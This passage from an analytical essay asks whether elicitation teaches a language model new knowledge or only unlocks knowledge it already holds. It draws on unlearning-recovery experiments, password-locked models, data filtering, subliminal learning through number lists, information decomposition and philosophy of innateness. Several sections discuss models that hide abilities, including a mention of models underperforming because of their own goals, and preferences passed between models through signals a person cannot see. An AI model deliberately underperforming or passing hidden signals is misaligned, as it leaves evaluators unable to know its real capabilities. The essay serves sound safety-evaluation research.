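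The subtraction C − b would give a badly wrong result here. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, T had 628 multiple-choice questions and V had 157. At 2 bits per answer, the elicitor supplied 1,256 bits, while the answer key to V contains only 314. Subtracting 1,256 from 314 would leave the model no credit, even if it answered every question in V correctly. The independent-facts design gives the right result because it accounts for what the supplied bits are about. The researchers still supplied a little information about V, at most about 5 bits, by using accuracy on V to choose among six learning rates and six stopping points.

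The experiments, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, tested three unlearning methods on historical dates, MMLU questions and a deduplicated set of questions about hazardous subjects. For these facts, which the model had learned in pre-training, fine-tuning on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the original model's. The original model was also fine-tuned on T, so practice with the question format does not explain the recovery.

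The 88% figure is a ratio of accuracies that include correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 57.2%, which is 88% of 65%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 32.2 of the 40 points above chance, or about 80%. Most of the knowledge was still there, but somewhat less than 88% of it.

Deeb and Roger checked the design on cases where they knew the answer. They made a list of invented names with random birth years, then fine-tuned a model that had never seen the list on part of it. The model's best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and picking the best of many runs could explain some of the difference. In another check, they stored birth years in the first half of a model's layers, froze those layers, and trained the other half to hide the information.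 Accuracy on the hidden birth years was 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on others to 83%.

Unlearning could itself leave a trace of the answers. One of the three methods trained the model on every wrong option for each question, which could in principle reveal the right answer as the only option left out. Recovery would then show that the information was in the unlearned weights, but not that it had survived from pre-training. The results on random birth years suggest that this trace is hard to use. When the model had learned the years from fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% after two of the methods, including the one that trains on wrong options. Guessing alone would give a rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the years.

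Information may remain in a model even when the recovery rate is low. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not uncover the others.

The design suits facts much better than skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an ability for which independent training and test questions are hard to find. Learning to write one program helps with writing others, so success on new programs does not show where the skill came from. Deeb and Roger also had to discard skill-based questions from the set on hazardous subjects. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) relaxes the design by fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text that does not overlap with the removed content. The removed content tended to return. The paper's point of comparison is a model retrained without that content, which ideally should not produce it after the same fine-tuning.

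### Models that never saw the material

The opposite verdict requires a model that lacks the knowledge, and the most direct way to get one is to remove the relevant documents before pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology topics that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text and found that filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities.

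The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics. Even at 1 bit per token, that is 300 million bits. This test ran for 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, which suppressed knowledge after pre-training, consistently failed within several hundred.

In the more telling comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their performance on the biology questions, while the filtered models did not improve. As in Deeb and Roger's design, the training data could hardly have supplied the answers, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the circuit-broken models.

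Filtered models can still use information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, the filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about biology and the passage supplied the missing fact. A tester who looked only at the score might wrongly conclude that the prompt had unlocked a hidden ability.

### Do the amounts overlap?

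Some studies compare suppressed and absent knowledge in one set-up. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without its biology articles. They also suppressed the biology in a model that had learned it, using RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the target topic. They then measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The suppressed model needed 13 million tokens and the filtered ones 85 to 92 million, which is roughly two thirds of the 137 million or so tokens of biology in the original training set.

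Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a much less clear separation with medical knowledge. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to acquire the knowledge as the unlearned model needed to regain it. A model trained on text with individual medical words and phrases removed needed 13 times as many. Filtering whole documents leaves medical passages in texts about other subjects. Rathi and Radford estimate that it set back medical learning as much as a 30-fold cut in computing power would, and that removing individual tokens set it back as much as a 7,000-fold cut. So "absent" covers a wide range, and partly filtered knowledge can take little more training to restore than suppressed knowledge.

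*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a case that needed even less data. A model with 1 billion weights, trained without the documents most related to medicine, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. This comparison probably understates the data needed to restore the missing knowledge. The unfiltered model had no special training on medical papers, so the filtered one could catch up partly by learning how they are written.

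In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi repeatedly adjusted another model during pre-training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This model needed 20 times as much text to catch up as the one whose data had only been filtered. The extra text reflects how hard the model is to teach as well as how much knowledge it lacks. Deeb and Roger had similarly objected to judging unlearning by relearning time, because there is no reliable baseline and some methods aim specifically to slow fine-tuning down.

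| State of the ability or knowledge | Model and measure | Data needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Present, password-locked | 7 billion weights, programming and mathematics | Often one demonstration |
| Present, password-locked | 7 billion, multiple-choice questions | A few hundred questions |
| Suppressed after training | 254 million, predicting biology text | 13 million tokens |
| Absent, articles filtered out | 254 million, predicting biology text | 85 to 92 million tokens |
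| Absent, documents filtered out | 1 billion, predicting medical papers | 100,000 tokens |
| Filtered out and suppressed during pre-training | 1 billion, predicting medical papers | 2.1 million tokens |
| Absent, documents filtered out | 6.9 billion, biology questions | Resisted up to about 300 million tokens |

Within each direct comparison, suppressed knowledge took less to restore than absent knowledge. Across studies, however, the amounts needed overlap heavily. One model regained absent medical knowledge with less than a hundredth of the text that another needed for suppressed biology knowledge. Differences in model size, subject and measure all contribute to the overlap, so a threshold set in one experiment should not be applied to another.

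The password-locked models seem to need far less information than all the others, but part of that gap depends on what the tester counts. At roughly 100 tokens per question, 500 MMLU questions contain about 50,000 tokens, half as many as the filtered medical model needed. If the tester counts only the answers, the total is at most 1,000 bits and the gap is very wide. Prediction scores and test scores also measure different abilities, so a model may match another at predicting medical text but do worse at answering medical questions.

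### Do artificial locks resemble natural ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why an ability that is hidden naturally might be harder to bring out than one hidden by a password. A natural failure may depend on context in more complicated ways than a password lock, which can be a simple switch. They had trained the strong behaviour on the same task they later tested, which may have made it easier to bring out. And the weak behaviour imitated the strong one, which gave reinforcement learning some partial successes to build on. Taylor and colleagues add that models that underperform because of their own goals might be harder to elicit than password-locked ones.

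In the toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models locked by fine-tuning with others locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. That is still a small amount, but the difference suggests that locks added at the end of training are unusually easy to remove.

Knowledge added in fine-tuning is also fragile. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applied unlearning to two models that handle both images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pre-training faded much more slowly. This fits Deeb and Roger's result that random birth years learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover than facts from pre-training. An experimenter who adds a fact through fine-tuning and then tries to hide it may erase it instead, and so wrongly conclude that restoring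 a hidden fact takes as much data as teaching a new one.

If natural abilities are harder to elicit than password-locked ones, a threshold based on locked models will be too low. A tester who used it would sometimes conclude that fine-tuning had taught the model an ability it already had. In a safety test, the tester would then underestimate the original model's abilities.

Many natural cases may also have no clear verdict. A model may hold only a faint trace of a fact, as with some of the medical identifiers in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. Such a model falls between the locked and the filtered models, so a tester has no known verdict from the experiments to compare it with. Greenblatt and colleagues used artificial locks because researchers knew of only a few natural failures of elicitation.

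## Why few bits can teach and many bits can merely unlock

The amounts of data that restored suppressed knowledge overlapped with the amounts that taught missing knowledge. Better measurements could not remove the overlap entirely, because a developer can build a model that needs any number of bits to unlock, and anyone can invent a task that takes only a few bits to teach.

### A long key with no chemistry in it

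Suppose a developer password-locks a model by tossing a coin 10,000 times and training the model to answer chemistry questions properly only if the prompt contains the results. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the model guesses and scores 25% when the password is missing, but gets every question right when it is present.

If the model can recognise the key but not predict it, the key's code length is 10,000 bits. The list of right answers takes only 2,000 bits, so C − b is negative and the model gets no credit. But the key contains no chemistry, and the developer could have used the same coin tosses to lock a model's knowledge of French.

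The subtraction gives a lower limit on what the model held, and zero is a valid lower limit. The large count isn't evidence of teaching, because it describes only one way of getting the performance. Another way may need far less information, as when a single demonstration unlocked a password-locked model.

A longer test can also help, because the elicitor supplies the key only once. If the model answered a million questions about arbitrary facts, it must have held at least 1,990,000 bits of the answers. A longer test does not help with simple skills, because C stays small however long the test is.

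The best defence of the proposal is to count only the bits from the elicitor that are relevant to the task. If A stands for the right answers and P for the prompt, the count is I(A; P), the information the prompt gives about the answers. The developer tossed the coins without looking at the answers, so the count is zero and the model gets full credit.

That verdict is right, but the tester can reach it only by knowing where the key came from. Well-compressed text looks random, so a string of 10,000 bits could equally be several pages of chemistry notes in a format the model has learned to unpack.

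### A short rule that nobody could have known

Suppose a tester invents an operation and asks a model, "What is 14 # 9?" The model can only guess. The tester then adds a sentence to the prompt: "a # b means a times b, plus the smaller of the two." A capable model now answers 135 and can apply the rule to any other pair of numbers. At about 1 bit per character, the sentence supplies roughly 50 bits. If anything below even a few hundred bits counted as unlocking, this case would too, although the model could not have already known a rule the tester had just invented.

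A defender of the proposal can reply that the model gets credit for its ability to use the rule. The model could already read a definition and apply it to numbers, and the elicitor only told it which one to apply. The tester can confirm this by inventing a hundred more operations and explaining each one to the model.

However, the reply is about a different ability. If the question is whether the model could compute a # b before it read the sentence, the answer is still no. Accepting the reply would also mean crediting a good enough learner with the contents of every textbook it could follow, and again crediting the fixed transformer that runs any program in its prompt with every computable task.

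It makes more sense to attribute each part of the task separately, which gives a clear answer for each part even if there is none for the whole. The English and the arithmetic came from the model, and the definition came from the elicitor.

Comparing b with C gives the right result when the elicitor supplies the entire solution. The combination of a six-digit safe carries 19.9 bits, so an elicitor who tells it to the model supplies all 19.9, and the model gets no credit. The comparison is less helpful when the missing piece is a small part of a large task. Suppose that making some compound takes a million bits of chemistry, which the model has, and one oven temperature out of a thousand possible ones, which it lacks. Supplying the temperature takes 10 bits and raises the model's success rate from 0.1% to 100%. The model then gets 99.999% of the credit, even though without the temperature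 it would almost always fail unless it could make a thousand attempts.

### Answers that exist only in combination

The relevant-bits defence assumes that a tester can judge the prompt's relevance separately from the model. The one-time pad, a simple cipher, shows why this assumption can fail.

Let A be the 2,000-bit list of right answers to the 1,000 chemistry questions, and suppose the model's weights contain 2,000 random bits, R. To write the prompt P, someone compares A with R one bit at a time, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If A begins 1011 and R begins 0110, P begins 1101. The model recovers A by flipping each bit of R where P has a 1.

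Separately, R and P are just coin tosses. A person who had only the prompt would find every possible list of answers equally likely, and so would a person who had only the weights. With W for the weights,

I(A; W) = 0,

I(A; P) = 0,

I(A; W, P) = 2,000 bits.

Charging the elicitor for I(A; P) now costs the elicitor nothing, so the model gets credit for 2,000 bits of answers when its weights alone contain no information about them. The tester could instead charge for what the prompt adds once the weights are known, which is all 2,000 bits. But the same sum works in either order:

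I(A; W, P) = I(A; W) + I(A; P | W) = 0 + 2,000,

I(A; W, P) = I(A; P) + I(A; W | P) = 0 + 2,000.

Whichever string the tester counts second gets all the credit, and nothing in information theory favours one order over the other.

The history of the strings can settle who supplied the answers. Suppose the weights contain R by chance, and an elicitor who knows the right answers uses R to work out P. The elicitor has then supplied the answers, encoded in P. Alternatively, P might be a random string that anyone can download. The developer, who knows the answers, compares them with P and stores the result in the weights. A user who pastes P into the prompt then gets the right answers without knowing any chemistry, because the developer supplied them.

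The three strings have the same joint probabilities in both histories, so no formula based on those probabilities can distinguish the two histories. The tester has to find out who knew the answers. When an elicitor writes the prompt long after training, and nobody planned for it, it is reasonable to attribute the information to the elicitor.

Ordinary hints can work in a similar way. If a model has to give a four-digit code, the hint "It's the year Mozart died" is enough if the model knows he died in 1791. The model couldn't work out the code from its knowledge of history alone, and the hint would be of little use to a reader who lacked that knowledge. Most people would say that the elicitor told the model the code, in a form the model could read.

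### Unique, shared and joint information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, gave a general way to describe such cases. They split the information that two sources give about something into four parts: what only the first source gives, what only the second gives, what both give, and what they give only in combination. They call the last two redundancy and synergy, and their framework is now known as partial information decomposition. For a model and a prompt,

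I(A; W) = unique to the model + shared,

I(A; P) = unique to the prompt + shared,

I(A; W, P) = unique to the model + unique to the prompt + shared + joint.

All the information is joint in the one-time pad, but all of it is shared when the model already has the 2,000 bits of answers that the elicitor pastes into the prompt. Subtracting the elicitor's bits then gives the model no credit, although it would have answered every question correctly without the prompt.

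The table gives the credit left for the model, in bits, under three ways of charging the elicitor.

| Case | Where the information is | Charge for the whole prompt | Charge for what the prompt gives alone | Charge for what the prompt adds to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10,000-bit key | Only in the model | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers pasted in, model lacks them | Only in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
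| Answers pasted in, model has them | In both | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| One-time pad | Only in the combination | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Subtracting the information in the whole prompt gives the same result in all four cases, so on this test it cannot distinguish a model that held every answer from one that held none. The last column always equals I(A; W), the information that the weights contain by themselves. That makes it the most defensible of the three measures, but a tester who could calculate it would already know what the model held. It also attributes all the joint information to the elicitor, which is wrong if the developer hid the answers.

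The split is harder to calculate in mixed cases, because there are only three equations for the four unknown parts, so somebody has to define one of the parts. The four cases in the table don't depend on that definition, because the equations have only one solution in which no part is negative. For other cases, Williams and Beer define the shared part as the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about each possible outcome, averaged over the outcomes.

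This definition can give strange results. Suppose a test has two yes-or-no questions with independent answers. The model contains only the first answer, and the prompt gives only the second. It seems natural to say that each supplies 1 bit of its own. Williams and Beer's definition instead counts 1 bit as shared and 1 bit as joint, because each source gives 1 bit about every possible pair of answers.

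*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy, and notes that researchers had not agreed on how best to measure redundancy or synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that an older measure, co-information, avoids choosing a definition but gives only the shared part minus the joint part. These would cancel to zero on a test where the model and the prompt each contained the same half of the answers and a one-time pad hid the other half, so that recovering it took both. The four parts help describe what an elicitor may have done, but a single figure for each would make the division of credit look more settled than it is.

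### The same labels in different words

Two elicitors can supply the same information and get different results because they write it differently. The researcher who fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 256 labelled tweets tried four pairs of labels for positive and negative tweets: "Positive" and "Negative", "1" and "0", "0" and "1", and "Horizontal" and "Vertical".

Once someone knows which pair of labels is in use, each label carries at most 1 bit, so all four versions contain the same information about the tweets, at most 256 bits. A one-line dictionary converts any version into any other. The untrained model would assign "Horizontal" a much lower probability than "Positive", so a code based on its predictions would use more bits for the same information.

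All four versions got the model to sort tweets. The researcher then added an instruction to give the opposite of the usual evaluation. Only training with "Positive" and "Negative", or with "1" for positive and "0" for negative, ever produced a model that followed this instruction. Swapping the meanings of "0" and "1" takes a single bit to describe, but it was enough to keep the model from following the instruction.

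The sensible labels may have connected the task to the model's existing concept of an evaluation, which it could already reverse, while the other labels may have led it to learn a narrower habit. The experiment does not test this explanation, and it used only one model, one small set of tweets and three training runs for each pair of labels. But it does show that scores on the original task can hide a difference in what training brought out.

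The same researcher had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose chess moves. Some versions presented the game so far as a single block of standard notation, and others as a conversation with one move per message. A short script can convert either format into the other, so both contain the same information about the position.

Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between block-format prompts with differently worded instructions. But models trained on the conversational format still made more illegal moves than those trained on the block format, although the difference in the quality of their legal moves was less clear. A tester who tried only the conversational format would have supplied just as much information about chess, but concluded that the model was worse at the game.

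These results make a large count even weaker evidence of teaching. One elicitor may supply thousands of examples in a form that the model uses badly, while another gets better performance from fewer examples in a different form.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

The tweets and chess games at least had an obvious connection to the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

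1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the separators between them.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction about animals, on the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In one experiment, Nief and colleagues used 10,000 training examples to raise the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. A person reading the numbers in those examples would see nothing about wolves. If each example contained ten numbers, the elicitor supplied about a million bits, while choosing one animal out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits.

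The effect depends heavily on which model receives the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. When OLMo was the teacher, the Qwen student named each animal less often than before training. When Qwen was the teacher, the OLMo student's largest increase was 1.3 percentage points.

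*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student models must start training from the same weights. That now seems too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

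The results also conflict on whether the effect requires LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it when they fully fine-tuned a Pythia model. So LoRA may matter for some models, but the effect doesn't always require it.

Part of the signal is how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that preserved only these frequencies. In Pythia models, the resulting lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect. Someone could count the frequencies but would have no reason to connect them with an animal without knowing how the teacher behaved.

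This is a serious problem for counting only relevant bits. The mutual information between the lists and the teacher's preference is the same no matter who receives the lists, but receivers differ in whether they can use it. A human judge who decided which parts of the training data were relevant would count zero bits for lists that can strongly change one model and barely affect another.

The student acquired a preference rather than an ability, and it already had the concept of a wolf. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions earlier results in which capabilities passed between models in this way, including the ability to predict the outputs of a simple network with random weights. Deeb and Roger's test assumes that the training set contains no information about the facts held back, but text written by a copy of the original model might carry traces of those facts in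 the same way. Text written by people would therefore be safer.

### Triggering and teaching in philosophy

Philosophers have long argued about a similar question about people. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy first suggests doubling the sides, which would make the area four times as large. After more questions, he agrees that the new square should stand on the diagonal of the old one. Socrates says he has only asked questions and taught the boy nothing, and concludes that the boy must already have had the knowledge.

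Socrates understates how much he contributes to the boy's answer. *Nature and Nurture in Cognition* (Khalidi, 2002) describes the conversation as notorious for its leading questions and its "copious supply of indispensable hints". Socrates puts the solution, the diagonal, into a question and the boy only has to say yes, so a count of the supplied bits would have to include the diagonal.

In a 1975 essay, reprinted as *The Idea of Innateness* (Stich, 2011), the philosopher Stephen Stich considered two ways to explain what makes a belief innate. One compares innate beliefs to innate diseases, whose symptoms may appear only years after birth but will appear in the normal course of events. This explanation is too broad, because children normally come to believe that night follows day and that water quenches thirst, and hardly anyone would call those beliefs innate.

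The other account comes from the *Meno*. An experience triggers a belief if it helps produce the belief without supplying its content, and teaches the belief if it supplies the content. According to Khalidi, the linguist Noam Chomsky's version compares the information in a person's experience with the information in the resulting ability. If the ability contains more, the mind must have contributed the rest. That remainder is essentially C − b, with experience in place of the elicitor.

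Khalidi defends a version in which an ability is innate to the degree that it would emerge from experience that is poor in information compared with the ability. The word "would" matters because an ability that appears after rich experience might also have appeared after very little, just as a glass crushed by a sledgehammer may have been fragile enough to break at a light tap. Khalidi's account therefore handles the random key well. The key's length does not show that the model lacked the ability, and the key has no chemical content that could have taught it.

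The account also applies however the information arrives. In *Innate Cognitive Capacities* (2007), Khalidi considers a scientist who gives an animal a new ability by rewiring its brain. The rewiring contained information, so it counts as part of the input even if the animal had no lessons. By the same reasoning, a tester has to count the numbers in an adapter as well as the words in a prompt.

### When learning goes beyond the evidence

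Stich raised an objection to the triggering account that applies equally to language models. Someone who has seen water boil a few dozen times may conclude that water always boils when it gets hot enough. Like most general beliefs, this conclusion goes beyond the evidence for it, so the account seems to make it partly innate, even though it is a standard example of something people learn from experience.

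Khalidi accepts that the principles people use to generalise may be innate. But both sides in the dispute accept such principles, so they leave them out of the calculation and ask what else the mind contributed.

For a language model, the equivalent would be to subtract what a good general learner could do with the same input. Testers could give the same prompt or training data to a control model that learns equally well but has never seen the subject, such as one trained on text with that subject filtered out. If both models improve by the same amount, the improvement is not evidence that the original model already knew the subject.

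This is a better response to the one-line rule than crediting the model with the rule, because a control model that reads English and does arithmetic could apply the rule just as well. The approach is harder to use when pre-training taught the model both the subject and much of its skill at learning. For instance, removing mathematics from the training text might also make a model worse at learning from examples of logic or programming. Philosophers can leave out the learning principles that both sides accept, but AI researchers haven't agreed on what to leave out.

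The philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished between learning a concept and having it triggered, a distinction that does not depend on the amount of information supplied. As Japola-DesVergnes (2013) explains it, a person learns a concept if acquiring it makes sense given the experiences that led to it. A triggered concept needs only the right stimulus and working senses. This distinction correctly classifies the random key as a trigger, because the key has no sensible connection to chemistry, and the rule for a # b as teaching, because the rule explains exactly why 14 # 9 is 135.

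But Fodor's test does badly with subliminal learning. The numbers in the teacher's data give the student no reason to prefer wolves, so the preference would count as triggered, even though the student did not have it before and the data produced it. The test also has trouble with demonstrations that remind a model of a task it can already do, because the demonstrations are sensibly related to the answers. Khalidi similarly argues that, in people, triggers almost always have some psychological connection to the abilities they bring out.

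### A line for each test

Khalidi's account compares amounts of information, but he does not recommend counting bits. He doubts that information theory can measure the content of even simple mental abilities. Many features of an animal's surroundings may also correlate with whether it acquires an ability, yet contain nothing relevant to that ability. The random key is an extreme example because its presence perfectly predicts the model's success.

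He recommends comparing performance under specified conditions, as biologists do with birdsong. They raise some birds in isolation from their species and deafen others, then see which develop a normal song. If birds of a species sing normally when raised alone but not when deafened, their song is innate relative to isolation but not relative to deafness.

Khalidi thinks innateness is a matter of degree, but that people can still draw a line. Engineers could call a glass fragile if it breaks under a hammer blow of 10 newtons, and set a separate standard for dropping it onto concrete. A glass might pass one test and fail the other without contradiction, as long as the engineers say which test they used.

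A threshold on supplied bits can work in the same way. A developer could record whether a model reaches 70% on a test with any of a fixed set of prompts, and whether it does so after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Each check gives a definite answer, and the developer can run both on identical copies of the model, which biologists cannot do with birds.

The results may still not fit on one scale. Khalidi points out that one species might sing when deafened but not when isolated, while another does the reverse, so biologists cannot always say which condition provides less information. Language models have shown a similar reversal. Worked examples were more effective than fine-tuning on the password-locked Mistral model, while fine-tuning was more effective on the circuit-broken one. Which model ranks as easier to unlock would therefore depend on the method.

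## Information, computation and the value of a hint

Counting bits does not measure how much computation a program needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put no limit on running time, so the length of a short program that plays chess by searching every line of play limits the credit a model can get for playing chess. If that program takes 10,000 bits, no model can get credit for more than 10,000 bits, however well it plays.

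Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, estimates that perfect play on an ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, this would take more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe.

A short program can produce strong but imperfect chess and finish running. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Anyone who reran its training for thousands of hours on specialised chips should get a similarly strong network, so the training code is a short program for strong chess. As Finzi and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures therefore imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy.

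### Answers that the question already fixes

The same problem affects the elicitor's side of the count. Let N be a 2,048-bit product of two 1,024-bit primes. Widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the primes from such a product. If the elicitor puts the smaller prime, p, in the prompt, the model only has to divide N by p.

But N determines p, so the Shannon entropy of p given N is zero. K(p | N) is also small, because a short program can find p by trying one divisor after another. By either measure, the elicitor has supplied almost no information, despite having done all the work of factoring N.

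A code length based on the model's own predictions is more sensible here. A model that can't factor N can't predict the digits of p, so sending p takes about 1,000 bits. This measure depends on what the model can compute, as well as on what follows from the question.

Aaronson discusses a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people could confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 by computing 40² − 3², but could not name the prime factors of 1591. Both answers express the same fact. On Aaronson's account, knowing such a fact means having a fast method for a whole family of questions, and people have one for multiplying but not for factoring. It is therefore clearer to ask whether a model can factor numbers of a certain size than whether it "has" the factors of one number.

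Proofs work the same way. If a theorem has a proof, a short program can find one by checking every possible text in order of length. Giving a model the complete proof therefore adds almost no information in Kolmogorov's sense, even if mathematicians spent decades looking for it.

### What a hint saves

The work that a hint saves depends on the search it replaces. Suppose a problem has 2⁴⁰ equally likely candidate solutions, about a trillion, and testing each takes a millisecond. A blind search takes 17 years on average. A 20-bit hint can narrow the search to about one millionth of the candidates, which cuts the average to nine minutes. In general, b well-chosen bits can shorten a blind search by a factor of up to 2ᵇ.

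The bits do not all save the same amount of time. The first saves almost nine years and the twentieth saves nine minutes.

When solutions are easy to check, a b-bit hint can't speed up a solver by much more than a factor of 2ᵇ, because a solver without the hint could try every possible one. If a model solves a problem in an hour with a 10-bit hint, running it for an hour with each of the 1,024 possible hints would solve the problem in at most 1,024 hours. A tester can therefore infer that anyone able to check the answer and pay for about a thousand times as much computing could get the same result without being given the hint.

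Finzi and colleagues observed a similar increase in computation during training. They used a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, which a fixed rule updates repeatedly. A language model had to predict the row after four updates, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. Revealing those cells would have supplied only h bits, but the computing power the model needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were trying all 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells.

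### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a dispute over credit raised the question of what a hint about method is worth. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether an initially smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

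The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems. They had obtained a similar breakdown, also with a smooth force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and then adopted their method.

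Buckmaster said almost nobody else he knew of was using this approach, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* He had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI says it began work on September 1 after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI later said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous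 two months to have influenced the system.

The two sides also disagree about how similar the methods are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that they appear to be different (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*), but Buckmaster disputes this. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says its separate result on the Euler equations used totally different methods.

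The basic approach was already public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but the force this required was not smooth. OpenAI's paper cites their work, according to the European Mathematical Society (2026), and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. A hint could therefore have pointed to the approach without explaining it.

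The value of such a hint depends on what the solver would have tried without it. OpenAI says it gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that call for a proof, and other groups the versions that call for a disproof. There are four versions, so naming the right one would supply 2 bits and cut the search by at most three quarters.

Naming the method could be worth much more. Live Science reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. If each method cost that much to try, and only one of 1,000 equally promising methods worked, trying them one at a time would cost about $7.5 billion on average. A 10-bit hint naming the right method would save nearly all of that. If a well-read solver would have narrowed the list to eight without the hint, the average cost would be about $68 million and the hint would supply only 3 bits. Both averages are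 probably too high, because solvers can drop a failing method early.

A rumour that someone has solved a problem carries information. If a company thought there was a 1% chance that AI could solve it, learning that AI had done so would supply 6.6 bits of information. The news would not reveal the method, but it might persuade the company to spend millions of dollars on the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a major problem can now set off a massive AI effort.

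We can't tell from these figures whether OpenAI received a hint about the method. If it did, the count would also depend on how the hint reached the model. The bits of a hint in a prompt would count as supplied by the elicitor, whereas a hint in the training data would be credited to the model under C − b, because the model's weights do not count toward b.

### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers have discussed an extreme case in which the person using a system supplies all of the computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary object, such as a rock, passes through states that someone could match with the steps of any simple computation. John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He concluded that whether something computes depends on an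 observer's interpretation.

Aaronson answers a version of this argument that uses a waterfall. Someone picks a set of possible starting states for the water, each leading to a different final state. They label each starting state with a chess position and its final state with the best move in that position. Under these labels, the waterfall plays perfect chess.

To use the waterfall in a real game, a player would need a method for turning any position into a starting state and reading a move from the final state. Aaronson conjectures that for any such method, there is another that plays equally well without the waterfall and uses about the same time and memory. He can't prove this without knowing much more about the physics of waterfalls, but the water seems unlikely to contribute anything.

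Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare the difficulty of tasks by translating one into another. A translator powerful enough to solve the first task could do so without using the second. They therefore restrict the translator, for example by giving it very little memory. Aaronson argues more generally that calling two tasks equivalent is meaningful only if translating between them takes a weaker kind of computation than solving them.

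### Testing how much work the elicitor does

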